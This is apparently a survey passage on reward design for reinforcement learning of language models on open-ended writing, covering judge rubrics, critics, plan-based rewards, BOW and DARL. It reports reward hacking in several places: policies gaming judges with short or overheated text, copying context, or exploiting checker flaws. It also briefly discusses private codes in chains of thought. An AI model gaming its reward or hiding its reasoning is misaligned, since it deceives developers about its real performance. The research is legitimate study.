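POLARIS uses human stories as extra examples instead of comparing the policy's stories with them. The researchers collected 1,388 human-written short stories and had Gemini 3 Flash infer a writing prompt from each. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes five stories for each prompt, and the human story is added as a sixth. A judge scores all six against the same rubric, which covers qualities such as pacing, character and voice.

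The human story doesn't affect the advantages of the other five, because the program calculates the group's average and standard deviation from the policy's stories alone. If their rewards average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the human story gets 0.60, its advantage would normally be +4. Rajendhran and colleagues multiply this by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps, so it is +1.6 once the factor reaches 0.4. If they had included the human story, the average would have been 0.43, and a policy story with a reward of 0.42 would have been slightly below average instead of slightly above.

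A story with a completely different plot can therefore earn full credit. The policy can also learn from the human text when its own five stories are about equally good. But the update makes the human author's exact words more likely, so copying remains a risk. The researchers publicly released only the version they trained without human stories, after considering their tests for repeated training text among other factors.

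The table compares versions of the model on the training rubric, this time with GPT-5.4 as judge. Scores on this rubric can be negative.

| Version | All lengths | Requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| Rubric judge only | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| Rubric judge and human story in the group | 52.1 | 44.1 |

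Most of the improvement came from the judge. Adding the human stories helped mainly with long requests, but it lowered the score on LongBench-Write, another test of long writing, from 82.1 to 81.2. Each version had only one training run, so the small differences may not be reliable.

Rajendhran and colleagues also saw policies exploit the judge. Very short stories scored too high because they contained fewer sentences to criticise, so the researchers reduced the rewards for short outputs. Models trained towards the rubric's positive qualities began to write overheated prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. In a blind test, two human readers still preferred the final model to the untrained one in 67.5% of comparisons, but often found the final model's language heavy or too insistent.

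### A critic that learns to spot the expert

*Escaping the Verifier* trains one language model jointly as the policy and as the critic that judges the policy's answers. The critic sees a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice, and the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Each earns a smaller reward for a tie. If the critic's tie reward is 0.55, it does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

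In theory, this reward can preserve variety. Suppose the policy always writes that a crack closed the bridge, while the expert texts split 50, 30 and 20 as before. When a pair contains the crack and high winds, a well-trained critic will pick high winds as the expert's answer, because the policy never writes it. If the policy then writes high winds and the expert text is about the crack, the critic will pick the policy's text as the expert's. The policy earns 1, so training makes high winds more likely.

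More generally, the best critic picks whichever of the two answers has the higher q/π, the expert's share divided by the policy's. Once the policy's shares are also 50, 30 and 20, every ratio is 1 and the critic can only pick at random or declare a tie. This fits the derivation by Cai and colleagues, which starts from the log-probability objective and yields a critic that judges one answer at a time. They added the comparison between two answers later to make training stable. A real critic would have to learn the proportions from contexts that mostly occur once. Their main results measure accuracy and quality, not variety.

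One of their tasks, Countdown, has several valid answers. The model combines four numbers to make 24. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, both (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 and 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 work, and a critic that checks the arithmetic should accept either one, whichever the expert chose. The other two tasks are harder maths problems and writing poems. For the poems, GPT-5 judges how often the policy's poem beats the expert's.

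| Training | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | Maths (7 billion) | Poems that beat the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| Critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, results with the critic came close to those with a program that accepts every correct solution. Valid alternatives probably don't fully explain the very low result for the probability reward. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model reasoned too badly for its probabilities to be informative. The poetry result depends on GPT-5's preferences, so it has the same weakness as other comparisons between human and model writing.

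The critic needed several safeguards. In the maths experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the critic no longer practised on earlier answers. Without that practice, it tends to forget how to recognise them.

The critic is rewarded for any correct identification, whether or not it is based on quality. If the expert texts use British spelling and the policy doesn't, the critic can identify the author by spelling alone. The policy is then rewarded for copying the spelling, and until it does, even an excellent explanation about high winds can lose. A developer could have another model rewrite both texts in the same plain style before the critic sees them. That might work for a report about a bridge, but not for a poem, because the wording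 is much of what the critic should be judging.

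## Rewarding a plan or a description instead of the answer

A critic that compares the policy's text with the author's can end up rewarding the author's wording, and so can a probability reward. One way to reduce this problem is to have the policy write a plan for the hidden passage, or a description of what could come next, instead of the passage itself. The policy earns a reward if its plan or description makes the passage easier for a second language model to predict. This second model is frozen, meaning that training never changes it.

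For the bridge, a plan might read "routine check reveals structural damage". It shares no words with "inspectors found a crack", but a model given the plan first should assign those words a higher probability, so the policy can earn the reward without guessing the author's phrasing. A plan about a storm would lower the probability of the hidden text, so a valid alternative can still score poorly.

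### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, built a reward of this kind for fiction, called Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI). They bought 30 novels published in or after 2024, which their models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. They used 22 for training, four for validation and four for testing. The training books supplied 1,004 chapters.

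The policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reads the previous chapter, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, a sketch of the whole plot and a synopsis of the chapter to come. The synopsis averages 7.4% of the chapter's length. The policy reasons about all this and ends with a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model then reads the same material with and without the plan, and a program measures how well it predicts the real chapter each time:

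improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.6, a 2% improvement, the chapter as a whole becomes about 10²² times as probable. This is because perplexity is an average over tokens, and a chapter has about 2,500 of them.

The reward rises in steps.

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
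| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The low first step matters early on, when useful plans are rare. In preliminary tests, the untrained model's plans made the chapters 0.06% harder to predict on average. Gurung and Lapata trained with GRPO, sampling 16 plans per chapter, with almost no penalty for moving away from the starting model (a β of 0.000001). The frozen copy also uses the policy's plans to write the chapters that readers later judge.

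The reward formula measures support for the real chapter without assuming that it is the only valid story, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says, but training compares plans with each other. The synopsis narrows the range of good chapters but still allows more than one. In *The God of the Woods*, one of the test books, the synopsis says that Peter tells Carl his son is missing, and in the chapter he does so by telephone. A plan in which Peter drives to Carl's house would fit the synopsis just as well, but it would make the author's words about a voice coming through the wires less probable, so it would probably score below a plan with a telephone call.

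The reward's steps partly protect a plan that keeps both possibilities open. If such a plan improves the prediction by 1% whether Peter phones or visits, it always scores 0.9. A plan that has Peter phone, and scores 1 when that is right and 0 when it is wrong, does as well on average only if at least nine in ten authors would choose the phone call. GRPO can undo part of this protection because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If every other plan in the group scores 1, a plan that scores 0.9 gets the same advantage as if it had scored 0.

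### What readers preferred

Gurung and Lapata recruited people who work in creative writing to compare pairs of chapters, 20 pairs for each comparison. The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the chapter with a trained plan, excluding ties.

| Criterion | Against no plan | Against an untrained plan | Against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% | 89.5% |
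| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% | 89.5% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% | 84.2% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% | 89.5% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% | 88.9% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

The overall figures amount to 13 wins, 4 losses and 3 ties against the first rival, and 11 wins, 6 losses and 3 ties against the second. A fair coin would produce at least 11 wins in 17 about one time in six, so the evidence that training improved the plans is fairly weak. It is also odd that a better plan helped so much with creativity and language but hardly at all with plot, at least against chapters written without a plan.

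The plan reward's large margin over supervised fine-tuning mostly reflects how poorly fine-tuning worked. Training on the 1,004 chapters made the model repeat itself, and readers preferred the untrained model to the fine-tuned model 85% of the time. Gurung and Lapata think a much larger dataset would have helped, but of the two methods, only the plan reward produced a usable model from just 22 novels.

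Splitting the judgements by genre leaves as few as five in a group. Readers preferred chapters written with trained plans to chapters written with no plan in all five science fiction comparisons. Leaving out ties, they did so in 75% of comparisons for historical fiction and 50% for both fantasy and romance. Perplexity also improved most for science fiction, by 1.68%, but it improved least for historical fiction, by 0.60%, even though that genre had the second-highest reader preference for trained plans. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the benefit nearly disappeared. Readers preferred its trained plans to no plan in 52.9% of judgements, and on creativity and language they preferred the untrained plans to the trained ones.

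The study measured diversity only within single chapters. Distinct words made up 33.2% of a chapter written with a trained plan, 32.7% of one written without a plan and 23.7% of one from the fine-tuned model. These figures show that the reward didn't make the prose more repetitive, but they don't measure whether the model would plan different chapters if asked several times.

### Whether an easier chapter to predict is a better one

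VR-CLI assumes that a model which predicts good chapters better will also write better chapters. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) uses much the same idea outside reinforcement learning. It starts with a good text and searches for the reasoning that makes the text most predictable. This method only requires assuming that the chosen reasoning suits that text. VR-CLI also has to rank plans for other chapters the author might have written, which is harder.

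Gurung and Lapata tested the assumption by comparing the improvement in perplexity with readers' choices. Over 60 pairs of chapters, the rank correlation was 0.33 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the score is somewhat related to what readers like. A much higher correlation may not have been possible, because when three readers judged the same pairs, their agreement on overall quality was only 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

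The trained plans give more reason for doubt, because they copy much more of the story material. In the model's reasoning and plans, the share of three-word sequences that didn't occur in that material fell from 60.7% before training to 29.8% after. Perhaps the policy learned to copy because repeating names and phrases next to the chapter makes them easier for the frozen model to predict.

In one pair of examples, the worse plan scores higher. Both plans are for the same chapter of a novel about girls in a home for unwed mothers, in which the girls cast a spell on a doctor. The untrained model's plan goes through the events in order and improves the prediction by 1.50%. The trained model's plan improves it by 2.58%, but its summary jumps ahead to a reunion between a mother and her daughter, then repeats over and over that the chapter ends with a sense of closure. The chapters written from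 trained plans were no more repetitive than the others, so much of this presumably had little effect on the frozen writer.

In the follow-up *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) report that the original reward led the policy to give generic writing advice, such as saying that the chapter is interesting. They regard this as a form of mode collapse. The reward steps may have contributed, because advice that helps a little with every chapter earns at least 0.5 each time.

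Their remedy subtracts the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book:

reward = improvement on the real chapter − γ × improvement on the random chapter

Suppose γ is 1. Advice to use dialogue and short paragraphs might make both the real chapter and the random one 1% easier to predict, so its reward would be 0. A plan that mentions the telephone call might make the real chapter 1% easier to predict and the random one 0.2% harder, so its reward would be 1.2.

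With this change, the ratio of different words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. A plan has about 100 tokens, so a ratio that low must come from pooling plans for many chapters. The plans had become more specific to their chapters, but again, that doesn't mean the model had several good plans for one chapter. In new comparisons, readers ranked chapters from the model trained with this reward above those from the untrained model, but Gurung and colleagues didn't ask readers to compare chapters from models trained with the new and old rewards.

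Subtracting a random book still lets a plan gain by predicting this author's habits, such as long sentences or old-fashioned spelling, because the other book has a different author. A chapter from elsewhere in the same book might make a better contrast, since it has the same style and characters but different events. Neither version helps a plan in which Peter drives to Carl's house, because that plan makes the real chapter less probable whatever the builder subtracts.

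### Hiding the context from the scorer

In VR-CLI the frozen model receives both the plan and the story material the policy used to write it, so the plan contains no new evidence about the chapter. Shen and colleagues prove that if a scorer predicts perfectly from the context, every piece of reasoning earns the same reward and the policy learns nothing. VR-CLI works only because real models use the context imperfectly, and a plan can direct them to the parts that matter. A plan might help a more capable scorer less.

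The alternative is to let the scorer see only what the policy wrote. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) did this with questions and answers. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought, then has to predict the answer from the chain alone. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reached 57.1% accuracy, against 63.3% for a version that could still read the question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap was wider, at 55.5% against 68.7%. But damaging the chain harmed its predictions more, which shows that the model was using the chain.

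In that method, the same trained model writes the chain and predicts the answer, so it could develop a private code. Viteri and colleagues found that other models, including the much older GPT-2, could also use the chains, which makes a private code unlikely. A frozen scorer gives further protection, because the policy has to write in language that the scorer can already use.

### Describing every plausible next word

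In BOW (Bottlenecked Next-Word Exploration), a method by Shen and colleagues, the policy reads a context and describes the range of words that could come next. The policy is prompted to avoid favouring one word and to list words only when there are few of them. If the context is about Mary, who works in a hospital, a good description would say that the next word is probably a healthcare job. A frozen scorer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reads this description without the context and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The basic reward is the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next in the text.

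Unlike exact match, this reward gives some credit to a description that covers both nurses and doctors, whichever word the author chose.

However, the description can also quote the context. In all three of the paper's full examples, BOW's descriptions begin by copying the sentence they are about. This gives the scorer the context, so a policy could earn a decent reward by copying it and adding little. Shen and colleagues allow this on purpose because they want descriptions that a reader can follow without the original text.

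Early in the work, they found that the basic reward sometimes let descriptions shrink to a few words or to a favourite answer with some padding. So they added a breadth term:

reward = P(observed word | description) − α × Σ |P(word | description) − P(word | context)|

The sum adds up how far the scorer's probability for each possible next word differs when it is given the description instead of the context itself. The value of α is 0.1.

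Averaging the reward over possible targets shows the effect of each part. Suppose that 50% of writers would call Mary a nurse, 35% a doctor and 15% a porter, and that the scorer gives the same shares when it reads the context. Without the breadth term, the reward is an ordinary probability reward, so the best description makes the scorer certain of "nurse". With the breadth term, moving one percentage point from one word to another reduces the reward by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Moving a point from doctor to nurse adds only 0.0015, so the total reward falls. Moving a point from porter to nurse adds 0.0035, so the total rises. In general, a word keeps its share if that share is within 20 percentage points of the most common word's, and a rarer word loses its share.

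The breadth term also makes the policy depend on the scorer's expectations, which may be wrong. The table adds a scorer that overestimates how often Mary is a nurse. Each cell gives the shares for nurse, doctor and porter.

| Scorer's shares from the context | Best description, basic reward | Best description, with breadth term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 35 / 15 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 35 / 0 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 85 / 15 / 0 |

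In the second row, a description that led the scorer to the writers' true shares would earn an average of 0.34, while the best description earns 0.47. The policy would therefore earn more by repeating the scorer's bias than by correcting it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth term can't guarantee unbiased descriptions.

These calculations assume that a description can change the scorer's probabilities freely, but the real method restricts this. A program flattens the probabilities, so that a word 32 times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely, and keeps only the 100 most probable tokens. Flattening stops any description from earning close to 1 by naming a single word, and it reduces the scorer's bias, but it doesn't change which word the basic reward favours.

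A scorer can also assign a much higher probability to one answer than to another after reading a neutral description. In one of the paper's examples, a dizzy marathon runner takes a bottle of something at an aid station, and the description lists water, sports drinks, juice and electrolyte solution. Before flattening, the Llama scorer assigns "water" a probability of 0.76 and "juice" 0.002. A Qwen scorer assigns "water" 0.9995. Shen and colleagues chose Llama as the scorer because its probabilities were less concentrated.

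A logarithm would suit their aim better, because it favours the writers' true shares without a breadth term. Shen and colleagues use the logarithm in their proof that the reward encourages informative descriptions, but they train with the plain probability and don't report a version of BOW trained with the logarithm.

### Small gains on general tests, larger ones on ambiguity

BOW trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on about 45,000 pairs of a context and its next word. The contexts came from long stories, and GPT-4.1 mini filtered out positions where predicting the next word needed no real reasoning. Using random positions instead lowered the average score by only 0.26 points for Qwen and 1.08 for Llama, so BOW doesn't depend much on this filter.

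All the methods in the next table use the same training positions. The log-probability method is a simplified version of RLP. One of the two supervised methods trains directly on the next words, and the other adds short explanations written by GPT-4o. The averages cover ten reasoning and knowledge tests, including MMLU-Pro.

| Training | Qwen: average | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Llama: average | Llama: MMLU-Pro |
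|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 58.5 | 67.1 | 50.5 |
| Supervised, next words (SLM) | 62.6 | 48.1 | 36.4 | 12.8 |
| Supervised, with explanations (ToW) | 68.0 | 55.2 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| Exact match | 66.4 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 38.6 |
| Log-probability gain | 69.6 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 49.8 |
| BOW, basic reward | 69.7 | 58.2 | 68.2 | 53.1 |
| BOW with breadth term | 70.8 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 52.7 |

Exact match lowers Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by over 12 points here. BOW avoids a drop that large, but it improves the models only slightly. With the breadth term, the average score rises by 1.2 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama. More than half of Qwen's gain comes from one test, WinoGrande, which involves working out what a pronoun or a gap refers to. Qwen's MMLU-Pro score still falls by a point.

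The effects are larger on the ambiguity tests. SharedRef tests ambiguous references, and a higher score is better. HoWN-Simple asks for a simple definition of a word with several meanings, such as "bank". Its collapse rate is the share of responses that give one meaning without hinting at others, so lower is better.

| Training | Qwen: SharedRef | Qwen: collapse | Llama: SharedRef | Llama: collapse |
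|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 48.2 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| Supervised, next words (SLM) | 36.1 | 41.1 | 28.4 | 85.4 |
| Supervised, with explanations (ToW) | 66.5 | 37.7 | 15.9 | 36.2 |
| Exact match | 56.4 | 48.5 | 13.7 | 25.0 |
| Log-probability gain | 15.4 | 61.1 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
| BOW, basic reward | 50.7 | 44.4 | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| BOW with breadth term | 78.9 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 7.4 |

BOW with the breadth term has the best result in every column. The breadth term accounts for much of the gain on Qwen, while on Llama the basic reward alone accounts for most of the reduction in collapse. The reason for the gains is less certain. In BOW, the model practices listing possibilities thousands of times, and a model with that habit will tend to mention several meanings when asked for a definition. Fine-tuning on descriptions that list possibilities, without any reward, might produce some of the same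 effect, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

Two other rows fit poorly with the simple theory. Exact match should narrow the model, but it left the collapse rate almost unchanged for Qwen and slightly lowered it for Llama. The log-probability reward should favour reasoning that keeps several words possible, but it made Qwen much worse on both tests. Defining a word for a user is very different from predicting the next word of a story, so these tests may reflect changes in how the model answers people more than changes in its range of continuations.

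In the study of 150 contexts, people judged the reasoning itself. They preferred the untrained model to the exact-match one for covering the plausible words, but BOW with the breadth term did far better than both, at 83%, compared with 52% for BOW with the basic reward. When annotators instead picked the description that best matched the word they themselves expected, BOW with the basic reward led with 81%, while the untrained model had 69% and BOW with the breadth term had 41%.

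Broad descriptions can still be informative. Shen and colleagues turned five benchmarks into next-word problems and had the scorer choose among the options after reading only the policy's reasoning. BOW with the breadth term was the best trained method in seven of ten cases. But with Qwen on WinoGrande, where only one word is right, it scored 66.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 67.7% and well below the 74.9% for exact match.

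Some of the breadth also comes from suggestions that don't fit the context. One context describes a patient with suspected sepsis and stops at "initiate broad-spectrum", where a doctor would expect "antibiotics" or a similar word. With the breadth term, BOW's description includes antibiotics, but also starting an IV and documenting the patient's condition, neither of which could follow "broad-spectrum". Annotators judged how comprehensive the reasoning was but didn't mark which suggested words would fit. Counting the suggestions that fit and those that don't would show whether a model has learned the valid alternatives or has only learned to be vague.

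## Adding further targets or a bonus for variety

Rewards for plans and descriptions still favour whatever helps a model predict one particular text. A developer can keep that text as a reference and either accept other answers as well or give the policy a small bonus for departing from it.

### Several answer keys for one gap

A program with several targets can score the output against each one and keep the best match, or it can add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the targets after a chain of thought. If the targets are all different strings, that sum is the probability that an answer sampled after the chain would match one of them.

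Averaging the score over several real targets would not stop the narrowing, because the crack would still have the highest average.

Zhou and colleagues tried extra targets with VeriFree, which rewards the probability of the whole reference answer. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of maths problems and had it answer the same problems. They then used the Math-Verify checking program to identify the correct answers, which gave each problem a set of equivalent forms, such as 8/5 and 1.6. Finally, they trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model with the original answers and another with the larger sets. The larger sets improved results only slightly across four maths tests.

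A likely explanation is that reasoning that leads to 8/5 also makes 1.6 more probable. Suppose a good chain gives 8/5 a probability of 0.60 and 1.6 a probability of 0.30, while a bad chain gives them 0.06 and 0.03. Counting both forms instead of one increases both chains' rewards, but the good chain still scores ten times as much as the bad one.

The sets may also have been incomplete, because they excluded any form that the checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

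### Ten ways to say "crack"

Paraphrases have the same limitation in the bridge example. Suppose a language model writes ten paraphrases of "inspectors found a crack", each with a probability of 0.03 after the earlier chain about an inspection and 0.002 after the one about storms, while "of high winds" has a probability of 0.02 after the inspection chain and 0.40 after the storm chain.

| Accepted answers | Inspection chain | Storm chain |
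|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 0.144 | 0.009 |
| Hidden text and ten paraphrases of it | 0.444 | 0.029 |
| Hidden text and "of high winds" | 0.164 | 0.409 |

With the paraphrases, the inspection chain still scores about 15 times as much as the storm chain, down from 16 without them. A policy that writes "of high winds" matches none of the eleven targets. Adding one target with different content helps the storm chain more than adding all ten paraphrases. The last row also shows a weakness of adding probabilities. "Of high winds" is short, and short phrases tend to have higher probabilities, so the sum can favour a reason because it takes few words to state.

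Real targets with different content are hard to find. A second newspaper's report on the same closure would probably mention the crack too, because both papers describe the same event. The builder needs writers who have seen only the opening, like the participants in a cloze experiment. For fiction, WritingPrompts already provides such targets, since it is a dataset of stories that different people wrote from shared prompts. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) use its prompts for training, but not its stories as targets.

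Even with real targets, a builder needs more than a few. The next table shows, for each reason, the chance that at least one of several independent writers gives it. If matching any target scores 1, this chance is also the average reward for writing that reason.

| Number of real targets | Crack | High winds | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% | 89% |

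Using three targets roughly halves the false negatives for high winds, from 70% to 34%. But the crack's lead over high winds grows slightly, from 20 points to 22, so training still pushes the policy at least as strongly to write only about the crack. With ten targets, the lead falls to about 3 points, and the reward behaves much like a judge that accepts any valid ending.

A language model could write alternative reasons far more cheaply than ten people, but some may be wrong, or as vague as "because of a safety problem". Gupta and Joshi find that random scoring errors mostly slow training, while wrongly accepted answers that a policy can learn to produce may halt or ruin its progress. In one experiment they cite, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", and the model's accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The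 builder should therefore have a separate model check each generated target against the visible text, and should discard targets that would fit almost any gap.

### A bonus for a slightly less probable answer

*DARL* needs no further targets. It starts from RLPR's reward, the average token probability of the reference answer after a chain of thought, and also computes the same score for the answer that the policy wrote. If *r*\* is the reference's score and *r* is the score of the policy's answer, then

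gap = max(*r*\* − *r*, 0)

reward = α × *r*\* + β × gap, if the gap is at most *r*\*/γ

reward = α × *r*\*, if the gap is larger

The weights α and β add up to 1. By default, β is 0.01 and the divisor γ is 10.

Suppose the reference scores 0.60 and the policy's answer scores 0.55. The gap of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.06, so the policy earns a bonus of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 on a reward of 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. At these settings the bonus cannot exceed a thousandth of the reference's score. A chain that raises that score by 0.001 gains more than the largest possible bonus.

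The bonus can still matter when the chains in a group are almost tied. Suppose the reference scores 0.60 under all eight chains. Seven outputs repeat the reference, and the eighth is a different answer that scores 0.55. Only the eighth gets the bonus. Because GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, the eighth chain's advantage is about +2.65, the same as a lone exact match would get in a group of eight.

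It therefore matters whether the less probable answer is valid, but no step in the method checks this. *DARL* reasons that if the chain makes both answers likely and their scores are close, they probably agree. But an average over many tokens can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the hidden answer has 20 tokens and scores 0.60, and one of the tokens is the number 750, with a probability of 0.8. The policy copies the answer but replaces 750 with 850, which has a probability of 0.1. If the other probabilities stay the same, the average falls by only 0.7/20 = 0.035. The wrong number receives a bonus of 0.00035, while a correct copy receives none.

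The same rule does little to reward "of high winds". After the inspection chain, the hidden text about the crack scores 0.65, so "of high winds" would have to score between 0.585 and 0.65 to earn anything. Its score is probably much lower. After the storm chain, "of high winds" probably scores higher than the hidden text, which makes the gap zero. A valid alternative can earn the bonus only if it is almost as probable as the reference after the chain.

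### How much of DARL's gain comes from the bonus

In the main results, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DARL raises the average over seven tests of logic, programming and writing from RLPR's 37.0 to 46.5. It also raises the score on WritingBench, where a critic model scores pieces of writing, from 67.5 to 70.9. When *DARL* adds the bonus to VeriFree instead, the seven-test average rises only from 43.6 to 44.8, and the WritingBench score from 69.5 to 70.0.

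A training run with the bonus weight set to zero helps explain the difference. Without the bonus, the formula is just the average token probability, so the results should be close to RLPR's, but they are much better on two of the three tests.

| Training | AutoLogic, English (logic puzzles) | HumanEval+ (programming) | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, from the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
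| DARL with no bonus | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.2 |
| DARL with the bonus | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 62.6 |

About two-thirds of the gain over RLPR appears without any bonus, so it must come from some other difference between the runs. On the logic puzzles, the bonus accounts for only 1.5 of the 12 points. The whole gain in writing depends on the bonus, which is encouraging because writing has the most valid answers. But that gain is a modest 3.4 points, and it shrinks to 0.8 when the bonus weight is 0.10 instead of 0.01. WritingBench measures the quality of the writing, so a higher score doesn't show that the model gives a wider range of answers.

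Llama's reported WritingBench scores are 66.3 before training, 53.5 after RLPR and 71.6 after DARL. If the first score is correct, these results suggest that the bonus prevents serious damage. But five of the seven scores for the untrained Llama model, including the 66.3, also appear in the row for General Reasoner, a method that started from a Qwen model. One of the two rows probably contains a copying error, and if it is the Llama row, the starting score is unknown.

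### What the reworded answers measure

*DARL* also tests whether training makes other wordings of the reference answer more probable. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, rewrote each answer three ways, with instructions to keep the meaning strictly the same and to add or remove nothing. The researchers removed duplicates, checked a random sample of 2,000 rewrites by hand, and found them all valid. During training, they inserted the rewrites after the model's chains of thought and measured their average log-probability.

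The model trained with DARL gave the rewrites a higher probability than the RLPR model did, but it also gave the original answers a higher probability, so the result may partly reflect greater confidence in the right content. A better measure of flexibility would be how far the rewrites' probability falls below the original's. Every rewrite keeps the reference's meaning, so the test can't show whether a model that had learned about the crack still considered high winds.

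The paper's sample answers show the same kind of variety. One question asks for a photon's wavelength, and the reference is 154.55 nm. The RLPR model answers "155 nm" and the DARL model answers "1.55e-7 m", which is the same answer in different units. This flexibility is useful if a checker can convert units.

The paper's other evidence is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which fell quickly at first under both methods. DARL's entropy was then higher in the middle of training and levelled off, while RLPR's kept rising slowly towards the end. The extra entropy might come from different conclusions or equally from different wordings of the same calculation.

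### When a narrower model learns better

The pretraining experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that variety can also have a cost. Their reward for a match is

reward = (1/*p*) raised to the power (1 − *p*)ˢ

where *p* is the probability the model gave the token. Setting *s* to 0 gives ordinary pretraining, where each of the bridge's three reasons earns an average of 1 at the right proportions. With *s* at −0.25, the averages become 1.14 for the crack, 1.12 for high winds and 1.10 for the lorry, so training narrows the model towards the crack. With *s* at 0.5 they are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.84, which slightly favours the lorry.

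They also tried two other changes. One gave a reward of 0.1 to every wrong token among the model's 100 most probable, as a bonus for plausible alternatives. The other penalized wrong tokens outside the top 100 by 0.1.

Each model went through pretraining on 500 billion tokens, a second stage on 100 billion more, and then 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. The table gives the average accuracy over six maths tests.

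| Change to pretraining | 4 billion parameters | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| Narrower (*s* = −0.25) | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| Wider (*s* = 0.5) | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 |
| Bonus for likely alternatives | 21.2 | 14.7 | 34.1 |
| Penalty for unlikely tokens | 21.3 | 16.5 | 36.0 |

The narrower model did clearly better than the wider one at the two larger sizes, though one row of the detailed results for the narrower 20-billion-parameter model duplicates a row for the 10-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's average is less certain. At 4 billion parameters, the narrower model led at every checkpoint until the last, when the two were level. The wider models also failed to stay varied, as their entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning, and their responses became much shorter.

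Narrowing seems to have reduced the range of solutions only slightly. At every model size, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts differed by at most about one percentage point between the narrower and wider models. These results are only weak evidence about open-ended text, because every test problem has one correct answer.

The penalty for unlikely tokens may be the most useful idea here for someone building such a system. It did about as well as narrowing, and it doesn't specifically penalize likely alternatives. In the bridge example, it would discourage a sentence about the river's width without penalizing "of high winds", provided that each word of that phrase stayed in the top 100.

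### Variety without a hidden text

DIVLM, a method by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, rewards variety without using a reference answer. The policy writes ten short stories for one prompt, and a language model labels each story's genre, tone and style and lists its named entities, such as characters. The reward is higher when the ten stories differ in these respects.

For genre, tone and style, the reward measures how close the group is to an even spread. With ten stories and three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral), the ideal split is four, three and three. If seven stories are sombre, two neutral and one humorous, each sombre story scores 0.50, each neutral one 0.83 and the humorous one 0.67. The humorous story scores lower than the neutral ones, although humour is the rarest tone in the group. A story also scores higher when its names do not appear in the other nine.

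Unlike DARL, the method checks quality before it pays for variety. The quality score is the share of three tests that a story passes: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no remarks about the writing task. Badly flawed stories get −1. The full reward is

reward = quality + average of the four variety scores, if quality is at least 2/3

reward = quality, otherwise

This stops the policy from earning the bonus with ten different kinds of nonsense. The threshold is still slightly loose, because the policy can earn the bonus with a complete story that ignores the prompt but passes the other two tests.

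Before reinforcement learning, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the underlying model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then restored part of its ability to follow instructions. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 new prompts. Coverage is the share of the available categories that appear among the ten stories. Semantic distance, which was not part of the reward, compares numerical representations of the stories' meaning.

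| Version | Quality | Genre coverage | Tone coverage | Style coverage | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
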